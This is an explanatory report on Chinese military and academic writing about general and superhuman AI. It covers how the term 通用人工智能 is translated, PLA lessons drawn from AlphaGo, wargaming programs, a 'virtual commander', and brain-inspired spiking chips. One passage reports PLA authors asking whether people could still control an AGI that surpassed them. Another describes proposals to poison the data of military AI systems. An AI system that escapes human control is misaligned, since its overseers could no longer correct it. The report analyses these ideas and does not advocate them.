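# Chinese military and academic writing on general and superhuman AI as a source of power

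## Who writes about general AI in China and what their terms mean

General artificial intelligence, or general AI, is AI that can handle many kinds of task, while most earlier systems handle one. Chinese officers, scientists and state planners have written about it since at least 2017, and some describe it as a possible source of military and national power. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, expects AI to reshape warfare, and a few of its teachers have also asked what war would look like once machines match or surpass humans. Civilian scientists debate how to build such machines and whether people could control them.

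Governments and analysts outside China read these texts for signs of what China intends. Most read them in translation, so their interpretation depends a good deal on how the phrase 通用人工智能 (tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng) is translated. It can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the mental range of a human being, or general-purpose AI, a technology with many uses and no claim to human-level ability. A city government that subsidises general-purpose AI is running an ordinary industrial policy, unlike a general who plans for AGI.

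### The institutions and where they publish

The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's main research institution. Its staff study strategy and how the PLA should fight. In recent years they have also worked on technology, and in January 2018 the academy was bringing in more than 120 scientists from across the armed forces. The National Defense University trains the PLA's most senior commanders and answers directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Rong and Hu, two members of its College of Joint Operations, wrote *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), one of the most direct PLA treatments of general AI. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. The National University of Defense Technology trains engineers and technical officers. One of its researchers, Liu Zhong,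 described work on an "external brain" for commanders in 2015.

These writers publish in a few places. *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the PLA's official newspaper, runs a long series of articles on AI and future war. Most of its readers are serving soldiers and armed police. The Political Work Department of the Central Military Commission publishes a second newspaper, *China Defense News*. Longer and more technical pieces go to journals such as *China Military Science* (中国军事科学). The Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University have both produced editions of the textbook *The Science of Military Strategy*.

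The civilian side is larger and more scattered. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a survey from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, described work at some 30 organisations and sorted it into mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired research and brain-computer interfaces. Recurring institutions include the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose name contains the disputed phrase. Companies also use the phrase. A national laboratory led by Baidu announced in 2017 that it would build a research platform for general AI, and in 2021 Alibaba's research arm set a goal of having the world's leading general AI model. Civilian scientists mostly write for academic journals, but they also give press interviews and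 brief officials.

Some kinds of text are more official than others, and State Council documents and Five-Year Plans rank highest. State Council (2025), the government's opinions on spreading AI through the economy (the "AI+" initiative), is addressed to every province and ministry and sets a target of more than 70 percent uptake of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. The national legislature approves each Five-Year Plan, although Paul Triolo, a China analyst writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), regards recent plans as high-level guidance more than planning in the old sense. A published summary of a Politburo meeting gives the leadership's line in a sentence or two and leaves the details to others. PLA textbooks show what the military schools teach, which is close to doctrine but not the same. Articles in *PLA Daily* rank lower. Editors review them for agreement with military and Party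 positions, so they show only what an officer may say in public. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study from the American research organisation CNA, similarly caution that articles across the military press may not be official policy, but show which questions the military community is considering. Journal papers, lectures and interviews give the writer's or speaker's own view, even when the audience is powerful.

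### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

PLA writers divide the history of modern war into three stages, the third defined by AI. Mechanization (机械化) brought engines and armour, typified by the tank division. Informatization (信息化), an idea with roots in the 1990s, brought computers and communications networks into military systems, so that a missile battery can fire at a ship that only a satellite has seen. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI, so that a swarm of drones, for example, can divide up its targets without waiting for an operator. The stages overlap, and Chinese officers still write about informatization as ongoing work.

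Xi Jinping gave the newest stage political backing in October 2017, when he told the Party congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". According to Janes, the defence publisher, the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 again puts the PLA's move to intelligentized warfare first among its military aims.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan read 52 articles that Party, state and military outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020, and found that most of the writers described intelligentized warfare without defining it. These writers called it a new stage of war that relies on AI and autonomous systems, combines human and machine intelligence, and uses AI in every military activity. They disagreed about much of the rest, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of the concept. Pollpeter and Kerrigan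 also distinguish "intelligentized warfare", which tends to mean the use of AI in fighting, from "military intelligentization", which covers everything a military might do with AI, though Chinese authors often don't make this distinction.

The term "intelligentized" covers AI that does only one job, so its use doesn't show that an author has general AI in mind. Intelligentized warfare includes software that picks out tanks in a photograph and drones that keep formation. Even the more ambitious plans don't necessarily involve general AI. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command and control as a distant prospect, with a "command brain" as the eventual goal, but such a system might be very good at command and unable to do anything else. The State Council also uses the term for civilian projects, writing of the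 intelligentization of research facilities and municipal infrastructure.

### Six terms for advanced AI

Chinese authors use six terms repeatedly, but not always consistently. The table gives the most useful sense of each, which for general AI is the stronger one.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow AI (专用人工智能, "specialized AI") | AI for one task or a small family of tasks | AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go and could do nothing else |
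| General AI (通用人工智能) | AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks | A system that could learn Go, then logistics, then law, as one person might |
| Strong AI (强人工智能) | An older term for AI with human-like general ability, sometimes with consciousness | A machine that understands an order, and does not merely respond to it correctly |
| Superintelligence (超级智能) | AI that surpasses humans in all or nearly all cognitive tasks | A system that plans better than any general staff and invents more than any laboratory |
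| Brain-inspired intelligence (类脑智能) | AI whose structure or mechanisms follow those of the brain | A chip whose circuits fire in pulses, as neurons do |
| Hybrid intelligence (混合智能) | Systems that combine human and machine cognition | A pilot who directs drones through a brain-computer interface |

Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence describe how much a system can do, while brain-inspired intelligence and hybrid intelligence describe ways of building one. A brain-inspired chip that only recognises speech is therefore narrow AI, and a general AI might have a design that isn't based on the brain at all.

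The clearest Chinese account of the difference between narrow and general AI comes from a 2018 lecture on AI to the standing committee of the national legislature by Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, describes specialized AI as having a single task, clear requirements and clear boundaries. Such a system can match or beat people at its task, and Tan's examples are AlphaGo and programs that diagnose skin cancer as well as doctors do. Superhuman performance at one task therefore does not make a system general, let alone superintelligent. Tan's example of general intelligence is the human brain, which sees, hears, reasons, learns and plans, and applies what it learns in one case to others.

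Tan, like many Chinese authors, uses "strong AI" to mean general AI and "weak AI" to mean specialized AI. In English, the philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind. A machine that could do every job in an office without any inner experience would be general AI, but not strong AI in Searle's sense. When a Chinese author writes 强人工智能 ("strong AI"), it is worth checking whether the argument involves consciousness.

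"Brain-inspired" is an even broader term. Hannas and colleagues found three uses of it in Chinese research programmes that carry the label. Some scientists write accurate mathematical descriptions of real brain processes and run them on computers. Others build ordinary learning algorithms and point to similarities between what the algorithms and the brain achieve. Still others call any AI brain-inspired because intelligence first came from brains. A laboratory that advertises brain-inspired work may therefore be simulating neurons or training the same kind of network as other AI laboratories.

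The term "hybrid intelligence" also has a range of meanings. Tan's use of it includes building models of human cognition into AI systems, people and machines solving problems together, and chips implanted in the brain. The PLA authors in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey usually mean a command system in which officers make the major decisions and machines handle those that must be made quickly.

### One phrase with two meanings

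Tan's definition of general AI is demanding because it takes the human brain as its model. Other Chinese authors use the same term much less strictly. Hannas and colleagues attribute this partly to grammar. In English, "artificial general intelligence" means an artificial version of general intelligence, and the only general intelligence anyone knows is human. In Chinese, "general" (通用) comes first and modifies "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) as a whole, so the phrase describes AI that is general and need not refer to human intelligence. A term that copies the English word order, 人工通用智能, exists but is far less common. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, Hannas and colleagues concluded that the usual term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might turn out to be weaker than a human, as capable or stronger.

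CSET's translators normally write "general-purpose AI" because they judge that Chinese authors usually mean a broadly capable system rather than one that resembles human cognition.

Usage is better evidence of what 通用人工智能 means than word order. The grammar shows that the phrase can have the weaker meaning, but not which meaning a given author intended. A Chinese author who does mean human-level AGI will normally use the same phrase, because it is the accepted translation of the English term. A University of Hong Kong glossary for interpreters, for example, has the entry *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧* (智慧 is a variant of 智能). CSET's usage has also changed. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) define general AI as a state in which computers reach or exceed human skill at most or all tasks, a much higher bar than CSET's 2022 definition.

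Four tests help with a particular passage, and they differ in strength.

- **Human-level ability.** If the author compares the system with a human being, or discusses machines that surpass people, the stronger meaning is almost certain.
- **The letters "AGI".** Chinese authors borrow the acronym from English, where it carries the human-level sense. Its appearance in a Chinese text is good evidence for that sense.
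- **Context.** Subsidies, data centres and factory upgrades suit general-purpose AI. Loss of human control does not.
- **Contrast with specialized AI.** This shows that the author means breadth, but not how much. Tan, for instance, applies the phrase "general chess AI" to AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi and nothing more.

The human-level test can justify reading a term differently from the translator's default. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan 2025) is an interview with Zhu Songchun, the computer scientist who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The headline of CSET's English version uses "general purpose AI", but Zhu means AI that resembles human cognition, whatever most Chinese authors mean by the phrase. He requires a general AI to complete an unlimited range of tasks, to notice for itself what needs doing, and to act from its own values and not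 just from data. He measures progress with a test that borrows from the developmental testing of human infants.

### Three passages

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen top officials, said that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence" (要重视通用人工智能发展). The sentence gives little indication of what the term means, but Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* provides context by describing what the Beijing city government did in the following weeks. The city planned to pool and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, form a data partnership with nine initial members, and give teams that train large models better access to both. All these measures would be justified by a large model that many industries can use, and none requires human-level AI. The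 state-run *Economic Daily* explained the Politburo's phrase in terms of universality, autonomy, creativity and a capacity to learn, without using human ability as a standard.

"General-purpose AI" is probably the better translation here, but the city also wanted research on reasoning, agents and "intent alignment" (making a model do what its users mean). Heide reads the documents as a turn toward the approach of OpenAI and DeepMind, which both aim to build AGI.

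*A switch to English letters in 2025.* The *PLA Daily* article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng meets every test for the transformative sense of AGI that the Politburo's sentence leaves unresolved. The editor's note uses 通用人工智能 once, with "AGI" beside it, and ranks it above ordinary AI as a form of intelligence "on par with that of humans". After that, the article uses only "AGI". Its English translator interprets the switch as a deliberate signal that Rong and Hu mean AGI in the transformative sense. The context supports this reading, since they ask whether people could still control such a system once it surpassed them. They also reject the view that AGI merely "enables" (赋能) existing equipment, and 赋能 is a standard term in industrial policy.

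Even so, the use of "AGI" is inconsistent. Rong and Hu call large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, "a representative form of AGI", and they respond to the claim that AGI is merely an enabling technology partly by listing things that military AI already does. Their article is about AGI, but some of its sentences may not concern a future human-level machine.

The translator found an ambiguous case on the same page. In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang describes AI as moving from its weak form toward a strong one and "from specialized AI to general-purpose AI", using the Chinese phrase without an acronym. The mention of strong AI suggests human-like ability, while the contrast with specialized AI suggests only breadth. The translator chose "general-purpose" to preserve this ambiguity.

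In the 15th Five-Year Plan of 2026, the planners encourage innovation in multimodal models, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, and add the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI"). Specialists who read the clause in the same month disagreed about it. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, Johanna Costigan translates 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" and contrasts it with American definitions that stress human-like intelligence, while Triolo translates it as "artificial general intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* presents the clause as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That claim is doubtful because, as a participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out, Chinese AI plans have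 contained the phrase since 2017. The claim holds only if the same words meant something weaker in the earlier plans.

The tests do not settle which meaning is intended, because the clause has no acronym, no comparison with humans and no contrast with specialized AI. The technologies listed near it are ones that companies are already developing, which favours the weaker reading. The verb favours the stronger one, because large models with many uses were on sale all over China by 2026, and the planners would have had little reason to "explore paths" toward something that already existed. In the plan's section on brain science, they also promise to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but Chinese scientists use "brain-inspired" so loosely that this helps less than it seems to. Trivium China suggests that the planners may have chosen a cautious verb because they were reluctant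 to tie national strategy to a contested concept. If so, they may have been content with a phrase that commits them to neither meaning.

For a passage like this, "general AI" is the safest English translation because it keeps the ambiguity of the Chinese. The choice matters because the dispute over whether Beijing is pursuing AGI rests largely on policy documents that contain these same six characters and no acronym. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is pursuing AGI.

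## What PLA authors concluded from AlphaGo

PLA strategists took AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017 as evidence about command in war, even though the program, one of Tan's examples of narrow AI, could only play Go. Whether they were right depends a good deal on how AlphaGo won.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a review from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, puts Go's complexity at about 10^360 possible states, compared with 10^47 for chess. The Taiwanese mathematics magazine 數理人文 explained that each turn offers too many moves for a brute-force search to look far enough ahead to be useful.

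It is also hard to tell who is ahead in Go. Strong players rely on a feeling for "good shape", as 數理人文 put it, and that feeling is difficult to turn into a formula. In chess, by contrast, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, scored positions with a formula of more than 8,000 factors, which refined old rules of thumb such as a rook being worth five pawns.

DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that built AlphaGo, used neural networks instead. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania 2017) describes two kinds. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, roughly how likely a strong player would be to choose it. DeepMind trained it on games between human experts, then improved it through self-play, in which the program played against versions of itself and made the moves that led to wins more probable. The value network estimates the chance of winning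 from a given position. It learned from about 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game with a known winner.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations selectively. For every move it played, it repeated these steps many thousands of times:

1. Start from the current board and follow the tree of continuations, always taking the move with the highest score. In simplified form the score is Q + cP/(1 + N), where Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the policy network's probability, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore.
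2. On reaching a position that is new to the tree, add it.
3. Estimate who is winning there, by averaging the value network's number with the result of a fast game played out to the end.
4. Carry the estimate back up the path and update Q and N for each move on it.

The search therefore tried moves with a high policy-network probability early, but gave them less priority as N grew unless their results were good. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

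AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean player of the highest professional rank, by four games to one between 9 and 15 March 2016. Lee won only the fourth game, after playing a move that AlphaGo had rated as very improbable. Tian (2016) wrote in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* that many people had expected a program to need another 10 to 30 years to catch up with top professionals. An upgraded version then beat several leading Chinese players in fast online games, according to *AlphaGo“出关”，新一轮人机对战来袭* (2017), a news item in a Chinese science journal. In May 2017, at Wuzhen in eastern China, AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, China's strongest player. Chinese censors had forbidden websites to stream the match live.

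### How the PLA received the matches

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) is the fullest early account of the PLA's reaction. It draws on Chinese military and technical publications and on conversations with PLA academics. Kania reports that AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol led to high-level seminars and symposiums. In April 2016, *China Military Science* printed a summary of one such workshop, under a title that linked the match to the intelligentization of military command.

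The PLA was interested in AI before the match. Pang Hongliang wrote in *PLA Daily* on 28 January 2016, six weeks before the first game, that the dawn of an "intelligentized military revolution" was visible. AlphaGo gave writers like Pang a widely known example, in a game that Chinese people have long associated with strategy.

The strategists whom Kania read called the contest a "great war of man and machine" and a turning point. They thought it showed that AI could do the kind of complex analysis and strategising that war requires, perhaps better than the human mind. One commentary compared the board to the battlefield and the game to the art of war, and said a player "approaches the game like the commander approaches fighting a mighty army".

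Senior figures also drew large conclusions about AI in the same period, though not necessarily from Go. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, expected AI to bring a profound military revolution. He thought the highest form of future intelligence would be a hybrid of human and machine, and did not predict that machines would replace officers. The Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called on the PLA to use the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command, planning and decision support.

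Some PLA writers went further and anticipated a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), the point at which combat moves too fast for human minds and officers supervise the machines instead of making each decision. This is more modest than the word's usual meaning in English-language writing about AI, which is that machines improve themselves until people can no longer follow. AlphaGo is poor evidence for the PLA writers' claim about speed, because it played at a human pace and won through better moves. A machine could also act faster than a human staff while having only mediocre judgement.

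Kania found no settled PLA view of AI. The enthusiasm was sometimes "perhaps irrational", but other Chinese military authors warned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the armed forces should use it where actual operations called for it. Kania also suspected that technical officers and operational commanders viewed AI differently.

### From the board to the battlefield

Set out as premises, the strategists' reasoning is short:

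1. Go resembles war.
2. AlphaGo judged whole positions better than any human.
3. So a machine can surpass commanders in strategic judgement.

The claim about AlphaGo's judgement is well supported, with two small qualifications. The program relied on search as well as on its networks, and Lee's one win suggests that an unusual move could still lead it into mistakes. The comparison between Go and war is weaker. AlphaGo's success would carry over only if war shared the features of Go that the program's method needed, and war mostly lacks them, even though both involve two sides, contested ground and planning several moves ahead.

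AlphaGo's tree search requires the exact board position that follows each move it considers, and the rules of Go determine that position. Nobody can predict with the same certainty what the map will look like after a battalion attacks. Go also has an undisputed winner, so AlphaGo's value network could be trained to predict who would win. A general can win a battle and still lose the political aim behind it, so it is unclear what a value network for war should predict.

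Practice is also harder to get for war than for Go. DeepMind needed only computer time to produce thirty million games, whereas China last fought a war in 1979. Kania expected the PLA to struggle even to collect and share data on its own forces and its likely opponents. Simulated wars are easy to run, but a program that trains on them learns the designers' assumptions, including any mistakes about how often a missile hits.

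Hidden information is a less serious obstacle for AI than it looks. A commander sees only a fraction of the battlefield, while Go players see the whole board, but since AlphaGo, programs have beaten top professionals at poker and StarCraft (a fast strategy video game), which also hide information. Yin and colleagues compared these games with computer wargames, which simulate battles between two sides under detailed rules.

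| Source of difficulty | Go | Poker | StarCraft | Wargame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden information | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long chains of decisions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strategies that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Units that must cooperate | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal sides | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chance outcomes with high risk | No | No | No | Yes |

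(Poker obviously involves chance in the deal. Yin and colleagues mean chance in how the rules settle a clash.)

The last two rows matter most because they interfere with self-play. Game designers keep the sides roughly equal, so a program can improve by playing both. In a typical wargame, one side has more tanks and the other has better reconnaissance, and a program trained as if the two were alike tends to play the weaker side poorly. Dice also affect every attack, so the same order may destroy an enemy squad or do nothing, and a lost unit never comes back. Such results give a program a very noisy signal for learning the value of a position. Yin and colleagues knew of no published work that had solved either problem for wargames when they finished their review in 2021.

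A wargame is still much more orderly than a war, so the table understates the gap. Yin and colleagues write that broken bridges, bad weather, low morale and unexpected reinforcements can disrupt a trained strategy, and they found little research on these problems.

In war, unlike in poker, an opponent can also alter the information that a player sees. In May 2020 an article in PLA Daily (2020) warned that breaking into an opponent's systems is normal in war, and that algorithms built on big data remain vulnerable to poisoned data. Chang suggests using this weakness against the PLA in *淺談中共兵棋推演變革*, an article on PLA wargaming in a Taiwanese navy journal. Chang expects the Chinese systems to infer the positions of hidden Taiwanese forces, and proposes contaminating their data and misleading them with tactical tricks.

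Despite these objections, if part of a war can be simulated well and scored clearly, a machine may find plans that no officer would have considered, much as AlphaGo found moves that surprised professionals. This could plausibly apply to assigning interceptors to incoming missiles, but not to deciding whether to start the war.

### Hu Xiaofeng and the problem of reading a situation

The PLA's own wargame designers knew these difficulties well. In a 2017 survey of the field, as Yin and colleagues summarise it, Hu Xiaofeng and colleagues held that the hard part of wargaming is simulating intelligent human behaviour. Hu's group listed five problems in compact Chinese phrases: turning the false into the real, the coarse into the fine, the dead into the living, the still into the moving, and nothing into something. All five are problems of understanding the battlefield situation and then deciding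 correctly what to do next.

Hu's group described the first of these abilities, understanding the situation, as a bottleneck that wargaming had yet to overcome. They added that a situation looks different at each level of command and calls for a different kind of understanding. This ability was central to the AlphaGo argument because the value network could assess a whole board at once, and Hu's group thought wargaming still lacked a military equivalent.

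In the same survey, they also looked forward to what AlphaGo's techniques might do for wargaming. In the title of a 2020 article on intelligent decision-making, Hu and Qi Dawei were still asking how far it is from game-playing to operational command. By 2025 Hu had co-written the *PLA Daily* article on AGI and war, which concerns far more capable machines.

### Prophet and the programs after it

Chinese institutions soon built programs to play wargames. Kania's 2019 China Brief article *Learning Without Fighting* describes AlphaGo as an inspiration of sorts for this work. The PLA also had an interest in such programs because it lacks recent combat experience, and a more intelligent "blue force", the simulated enemy in Chinese exercises, would give its officers better practice. Its use of AI in military analysis also predates AlphaGo, with early expert systems (programs that apply rules taken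 from specialists) dating from the late 1980s.

In September 2017 the National Defense University's joint operations school hosted the first national forum on AI and wargaming, where the Institute of Automation's program CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams 7–1 without human help during play. In December it beat leading teams 3–1. The following April, a rocket research academy held a contest called Decisive Victory, in which an "AI commander" named Xiao Yi defeated players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University 6–2. More programs competed against people and each other in another tournament that autumn.

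The lopsided scores count for less than AlphaGo's because Lee and Ke were among the best Go players alive, while Xiao Yi's opponents came from a research academy and a university. The early scenarios were also fairly simple land battles, and the organisers planned to move on to naval, air and cyber warfare. China Brief cautions that moving from such contests to a real battlefield would be difficult because combat is much more complex.

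The design of most of these programs further weakens the comparison. Yin and colleagues, from the institute that built Prophet, reported that most Chinese wargame programs since 2017 have run on rules that programmers drew from the experience of good human players. Such programs are fairly simple to build and easy to understand, but they adapt poorly to new environments and are limited by what the players they copy already know. They can win by acting quickly and avoiding careless mistakes, so their wins don't support the idea that machines will discover strategies beyond human reach, which is what had impressed people about AlphaGo.

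By 2021 Chinese researchers had tried several programs that learn for themselves. Two of the experiments that Yin and colleagues describe used greatly scaled-down battles, one between equal forces of tanks and infantry fighting vehicles and the other with two tanks on each side. AlphaWar was more ambitious. It learned partly from human examples and partly from self-play, and its designers wanted it to learn a variety of strategies so that no single counter-strategy would defeat it.

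In 2020 AlphaWar played against professional-level wargamers, and its developers said it passed the Turing test, which assesses whether a machine can be mistaken for a person. The *South China Morning Post* journalist Chen reported in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that experienced players played many rounds with or against it without recognising it as a machine. But AlphaWar still trailed the best human players in coordinating units and using weapons.

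Later work includes programs that predict the outcome of a wargame from its current state. Chen, Shang and colleagues trained and tested such a model on recordings of 108 matches from 2021 in *基于异构图神经网络的可解释兵棋态势预测方法* (2025). It was right up to 90.91 percent of the time, about 9.09 percent better than the models they compared it with. Of the Chinese work covered here, this model is the closest to AlphaGo's value network, but the evidence for its accuracy is weak. The percentages match 20 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, so the improvement may amount to two matches.

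### The virtual commander

In 2024 a different project drew much more attention abroad. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* described a "virtual commander" built at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang by a team under the senior engineer Jia Chenxing. The program holds supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA, but it commands no real forces, and the team keeps it inside the laboratory. Chinese rules reserve command of the armed forces for people and, ultimately, the Party.

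Jia's team built its AI commander for a different purpose from AlphaGo's, although the headline invites the comparison. DeepMind wanted a program that would beat every player, while Jia's team wanted one that would behave like a particular kind of general, mistakes included. The team modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, habits of thought, personality and flaws. Digital Watch's *Chinese scientists develop world’s first AI military commander* reports that it can reproduce the weaknesses of celebrated Chinese generals such as Peng Dehuai, who led China's forces in the Korean War.

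Jia, Ming and Ge (2025), in *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, start from the need to test plans for joint operations in simulation. The simulated commanders in existing systems make poor decisions, so it is hard to run these tests without a person in the loop. A believable artificial commander would let a staff run a plan repeatedly and find where it fails. A machine that decides much better than people do could be a drawback for this purpose, because the plan has to work against real officers.

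The virtual commander is evidence that the PLA wants better simulations. It would be evidence about real command only if someone had compared its decisions with those of good commanders, in situations its designers had not prepared and with outcomes the simulator had not generated.

Reports of this kind also need careful reading. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post*, citing a paper in a Chinese command-and-control journal, reported that a military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which the article named, fell 11.5 percent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputed the story and the supposed link between Baidu and the PLA.

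### Language models and wargames

All these programs are narrow, even by the standards of wargaming. A change of map or forces can make what a program has learned useless. Yin and colleagues therefore suggested training a large model across many wargame scenarios, and they described large models in general as one path toward 通用人工智能. Their article reports no results for this proposal, but the proposal connects the work that followed AlphaGo with the search for more general AI.

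Military researchers took up language models after ChatGPT made them famous. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) of the Academy of Military Sciences write in *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限* that such tools could greatly improve the intelligence available to a command system, or lead to catastrophe because of their limitations. Defense One (2025) reports that researchers at the National Defense University see language models as pivotal to military operations, partly because they process large amounts of data quickly. This hope is much more modest than the one AlphaGo inspired, because a model doesn't need strategic genius to summarise reports for a general.

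Some researchers have also tried to give language models the commander's role. *Command-agent* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) proposes rebuilding both war simulation and command decision-making around them. A language model has broad knowledge and can interpret written orders, so it may cope better with an unfamiliar scenario than a program trained on only one battle. But scoring remains a problem, because a language model can easily produce a plausible plan, while checking that plan is hard and usually means running it in another simulation.

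The PLA's everyday wargaming has meanwhile grown along more conventional lines. In November 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control issued a design standard, *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025). A state television report the next month, Huanqiu's *从手工到智能 我军兵棋系统迈向“人机协同”新阶段*, called 2025 the first year of large-scale wargame pilots across the armed forces and showed 20 units demonstrating their work in Henan province. The dozens of systems on display were built on the principle of "one war, one game" (一战一棋), with separate rules and a separate environment for each battle. The headline describes the PLA's wargame systems as moving toward a new stage of "human–machine collaboration". That December's national wargame finals had a separate event for mixed teams of people and machines, which students from Beijing University of Chemical Technology won, according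 to the university's *Students from the College of Information Science and Technology* (2025).

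## Brain-inspired intelligence as a military route to general AI

Some PLA authors conclude that engineers should learn from the brains of good officers, who can usually cope when the map changes in a wargame, whereas programs tend to fail. Many Chinese scientists expect this brain-inspired approach to lead to general AI. *Minds at War* (Kania 2020) quotes and cites the main Chinese military texts on the subject.

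### Why the brain appeals to soldiers

The case for brain-inspired AI starts from the weaknesses of ordinary AI. In *China AI-Brain Research* (2020), Hannas, Chang and colleagues list three: it does only one task well, needs many examples, and uses a lot of hardware and power. They put the human brain's power use at 25 watts, though 20 is the more common estimate. The brain also learns new tasks without losing old ones, applies knowledge from one field to another, and makes sense of ambiguous information. *脑启发的人工智能研究进展与展望*, a Chinese review of brain-inspired AI by Yang, Shen and colleagues, similarly finds deep learning poor at flexible reasoning where conditions change or resources are scarce.

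Both problems arise on a battlefield. A drone runs on a battery and may lose its link to a data centre. A system can't be trained on thousands of recorded examples of a war that hasn't happened, and the enemy will try to do something unfamiliar. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, by Hannas and Chang, quotes a related point that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences made about civilian systems in 2019. Zeng said that even a specialized system is likely to meet situations its designers did not expect, and that some general ability may make it more robust.

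The military case was put most directly by He Fuchu, a major general known for genomics research who ran the Academy of Military Medical Sciences before becoming a vice president of the Academy of Military Sciences. In a passage that Kania translates, He Fuchu predicted "revolutionary breakthroughs" in information processing modelled on the human brain, including low-power computing, active learning and autonomous decision-making, that would produce highly autonomous combat forces. Kania also cites a January 2019 *PLA Daily* article for the idea that imitating human cognition could lead to weapons that reason and judge about as well as a person, but calls the idea seemingly speculative.

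In the passages that Kania quotes, no PLA officer names general AI as the goal, although human-like judgement in a weapon comes close. Civilian scientists explicitly link brain-inspired AI to general AI. In a survey that Hannas and Chang report, 74 percent of Chinese AI scientists thought the first would lead to the second, as did 83 percent of the specialists in brain-inspired work. The specialists have an obvious stake in the answer, and respondents may have understood "general AI" differently. The specialists were more cautious about timing and expected it to take more than ten years, while the other AI scientists were split between five to ten years and more than ten.

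### Spiking neurons and the chips that run them

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number every time the network runs. A spiking neuron collects input over time and sends nothing until its total reaches a threshold. Then it sends one pulse, the spike, and starts again. In the most common simple model, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, the total also drains away a little at each step. With a reset to zero after each spike, the rule that Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give is

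v(t+1) = λ · (1 − s(t)) · v(t) + x(t+1)

Here v is the stored total, x is the new input, and λ is the fraction of the total that carries over from one step to the next. The value of s is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that λ is 0.8, the threshold is 1, and an input of 0.5 arrives at three steps in a row.

| Step | New input | Left over from before | Total | Spike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
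| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | No |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.22 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

If the same three inputs arrive three steps apart, the total reaches only 0.5, 0.76 and 0.89, and the neuron never fires. The neuron therefore responds to the timing of inputs as well as their quantity, and it is silent most of the time.

A conventional computer keeps its memory and processor apart and uses much of its time and power moving data between them. *Advances and Trends in Neuromorphic Computing Chips*, an article on Zhejiang University's Darwin series, describes chips that save energy by putting memory and computation together and running circuits only when a spike arrives. Because a spike is either present or absent, the chip can add a weight where an ordinary chip would have to multiply. The article presents this as a path to energy-efficient general intelligence, but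 the mechanism explains only the energy saving, not how general intelligence would arise.

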